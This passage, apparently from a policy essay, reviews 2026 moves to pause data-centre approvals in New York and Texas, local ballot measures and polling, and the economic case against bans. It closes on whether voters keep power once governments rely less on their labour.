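A government that no longer needed its citizens could undo any of these protections, some faster than others. It could stop a payment in its next budget. Taking back reserved land would mean evicting people, which is slower and more visible, and taking privately held shares would require the courts to cooperate. The government would probably keep the taxes for the revenue but spend the money on something else.

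### New York and Texas pause approvals

American states began to pause approvals for data centres in 2026, mostly because of concern about bills, water and noise. New York acted first, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order on 14 July that paused state environmental permits for projects of 50 MW or more for up to a year, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). The legislature had passed a broader bill in June, which covered projects of 20 MW or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). The state gave up little at first because it had hardly any data centres, according to Izaguirre (2026), in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*.

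On 3 August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre applying to join the state's main grid, and said none could move forward until it was complete. Companies had asked for more than 474 GW, over five times the grid's record demand, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Most of that demand will never materialise. In September the grid operator, ERCOT, placed only 66 GW in its top tier and excluded 302 GW from its first joint study of large projects.

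The Texas pause had two parts, which National Law Review distinguishes:

- From 3 August, ERCOT stopped approving grid power for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. There was no public sign by 28 November that it had started again.
- On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres. Some construction permits still went through until campaigners objected in October and the regulator suspended them, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The regulator was issuing permits again by 16 November, before ERCOT had published its findings.

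After Governor Abbott's pause on Texas data center permits, one of the first new permits went to SpaceX for a $24 billion project, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Abbott never declared a formal moratorium. On 3 November he lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to stop all approvals until the legislature passed new laws, according to CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor's race*. She takes office on 19 January 2027. She has said in an interview that her moratorium would affect only new permits, and about 25 GW of projects are already under construction in Texas, according to Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers*.

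Residents have learned little from the audit so far. Although 95% of the projects answered ERCOT's questions, by 3 December only six of more than 400 had agreed to publish their answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT was due to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to the state's utility regulators a week later.

### Local ballots and national politics

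Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on 3 November and chose new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects. Some trackers count as many as 46 measures because they disagree about what to include.

Few of the measures were complete bans. Many cap a site's power demand, typically at 25 MW, or pause approvals for a set period, such as 180 days. Urbana and Hubbard in Ohio banned data centres, with 76% and 77% of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, as The New Republic's *10 States With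 Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports.

In a Gallup survey published in May, 71% of Americans opposed data centres in their area, according to Smith. By comparison, opposition to nuclear power stations peaked at 63% in 2001. In polls for the news site Heatmap, support for a local data centre fell from 43% in August 2025 to 21% about a year later. But *'Clearly, people hate data centers'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that only 8% of the opponents live near one, so most are reacting to what they have heard or what they fear will come.

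The federal government has mostly tried to speed up building. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to issue permits for large data centres faster and to make federal land available. He has said that communities that reject data centres will end up "backwards and poor", according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). He has also tried to limit the cost to households. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* mentions an energy dividend for local communities and a pledge by technology companies to pay their own way. This pledge is weaker than the Texas contract, which would bind each customer. In August, Smith described the bills in Congress as mild and saw no strong move towards a national pause.

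### The case against bans

Smith wants limits in the long run, but warns that banning data centres now would hurt an already weak American economy. He calls their construction the main engine of its growth, and thinks a general ban would put many people out of work and reduce their retirement savings. Share prices give some support to the point about savings. Zeitlin reports that in the days after the Texas election, the data centre developer CoreWeave lost almost 19% of its value and the construction company Sterling Infrastructure lost 32%. These falls reflect investors' fears, but don't measure how much a moratorium would reduce output or employment. Krugman thinks the AI investment boom could end in a recession anyway, because the grid can't supply all the data centres under construction. In that case, a ban might bring forward a slump that was already likely.

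Bans can also move data centres without reducing their number. Smith argues that a few state bans would not slow AI, because a data centre in Texas can do the same work as one in New York. If most states restricted data centres, companies could look for countries with weaker rules or poor counties that could not afford to turn down the tax revenue. Musk, who had backed Abbott, wrote the morning after the election that data centres in space were "looking pretty appealing right now".

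Companies can also adapt to the thresholds by building several smaller sites. OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for sites of 20 to 30 MW because their largest projects face delays, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of these would fit under a 25 MW cap. National Law Review points out that local limits may benefit the owners of existing data centres, who face less new competition and can charge higher rents.

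These objections are stronger against sudden local bans than against Smith's proposal. Congress could announce a national energy limit years in advance and set it high enough for projects already under construction. That would avoid most of the sudden loss and stop companies from playing one state against another, but companies could still go abroad.

### Whether votes would be enough

The 2026 campaigns show that voters can defeat a much richer industry. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites a campaign group as saying that companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. More than half of the measures began with citizens rather than officials. Abbott had welcomed data centres only months before he ordered the audit.

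Voters have been less successful against projects that officials had already approved. State law often protects existing permits, so a new limit may not apply to them. In the Alabama city where QTS is clearing the forest, voters removed the mayor and the work continued. One resident told Marketplace, "We're powerless." More than 300 local bans across the country had delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 GW, according to Tom's Hardware, while companies expected to open 38 GW by 2027. Osmonbekov gives a much higher count of at least 48 projects, worth $156 billion, but it includes projects that local resistance blocked or stalled without a formal ban.

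Campaigners won these votes without going on strike, so people can evidently restrain an industry without working for it. But the voters were also workers, customers and taxpayers, and the officials who carry out their decisions are human. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have argued that democracy spread partly because industrialisation gave workers economic power. If they are right, votes could lose their force once workers no longer have that power. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive the loss but warn against assuming it will.

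Data centres provide about a third of local revenue in Loudoun County, Virginia. In March 2025 the county's elected board stopped approving new ones automatically and began to require a public hearing and a vote on each, putting residents' complaints ahead of its largest source of growth. This is only a partial test of whether a government that relies on data centre revenue will respond to residents, because the board still depended on them for votes and for much of its other revenue.
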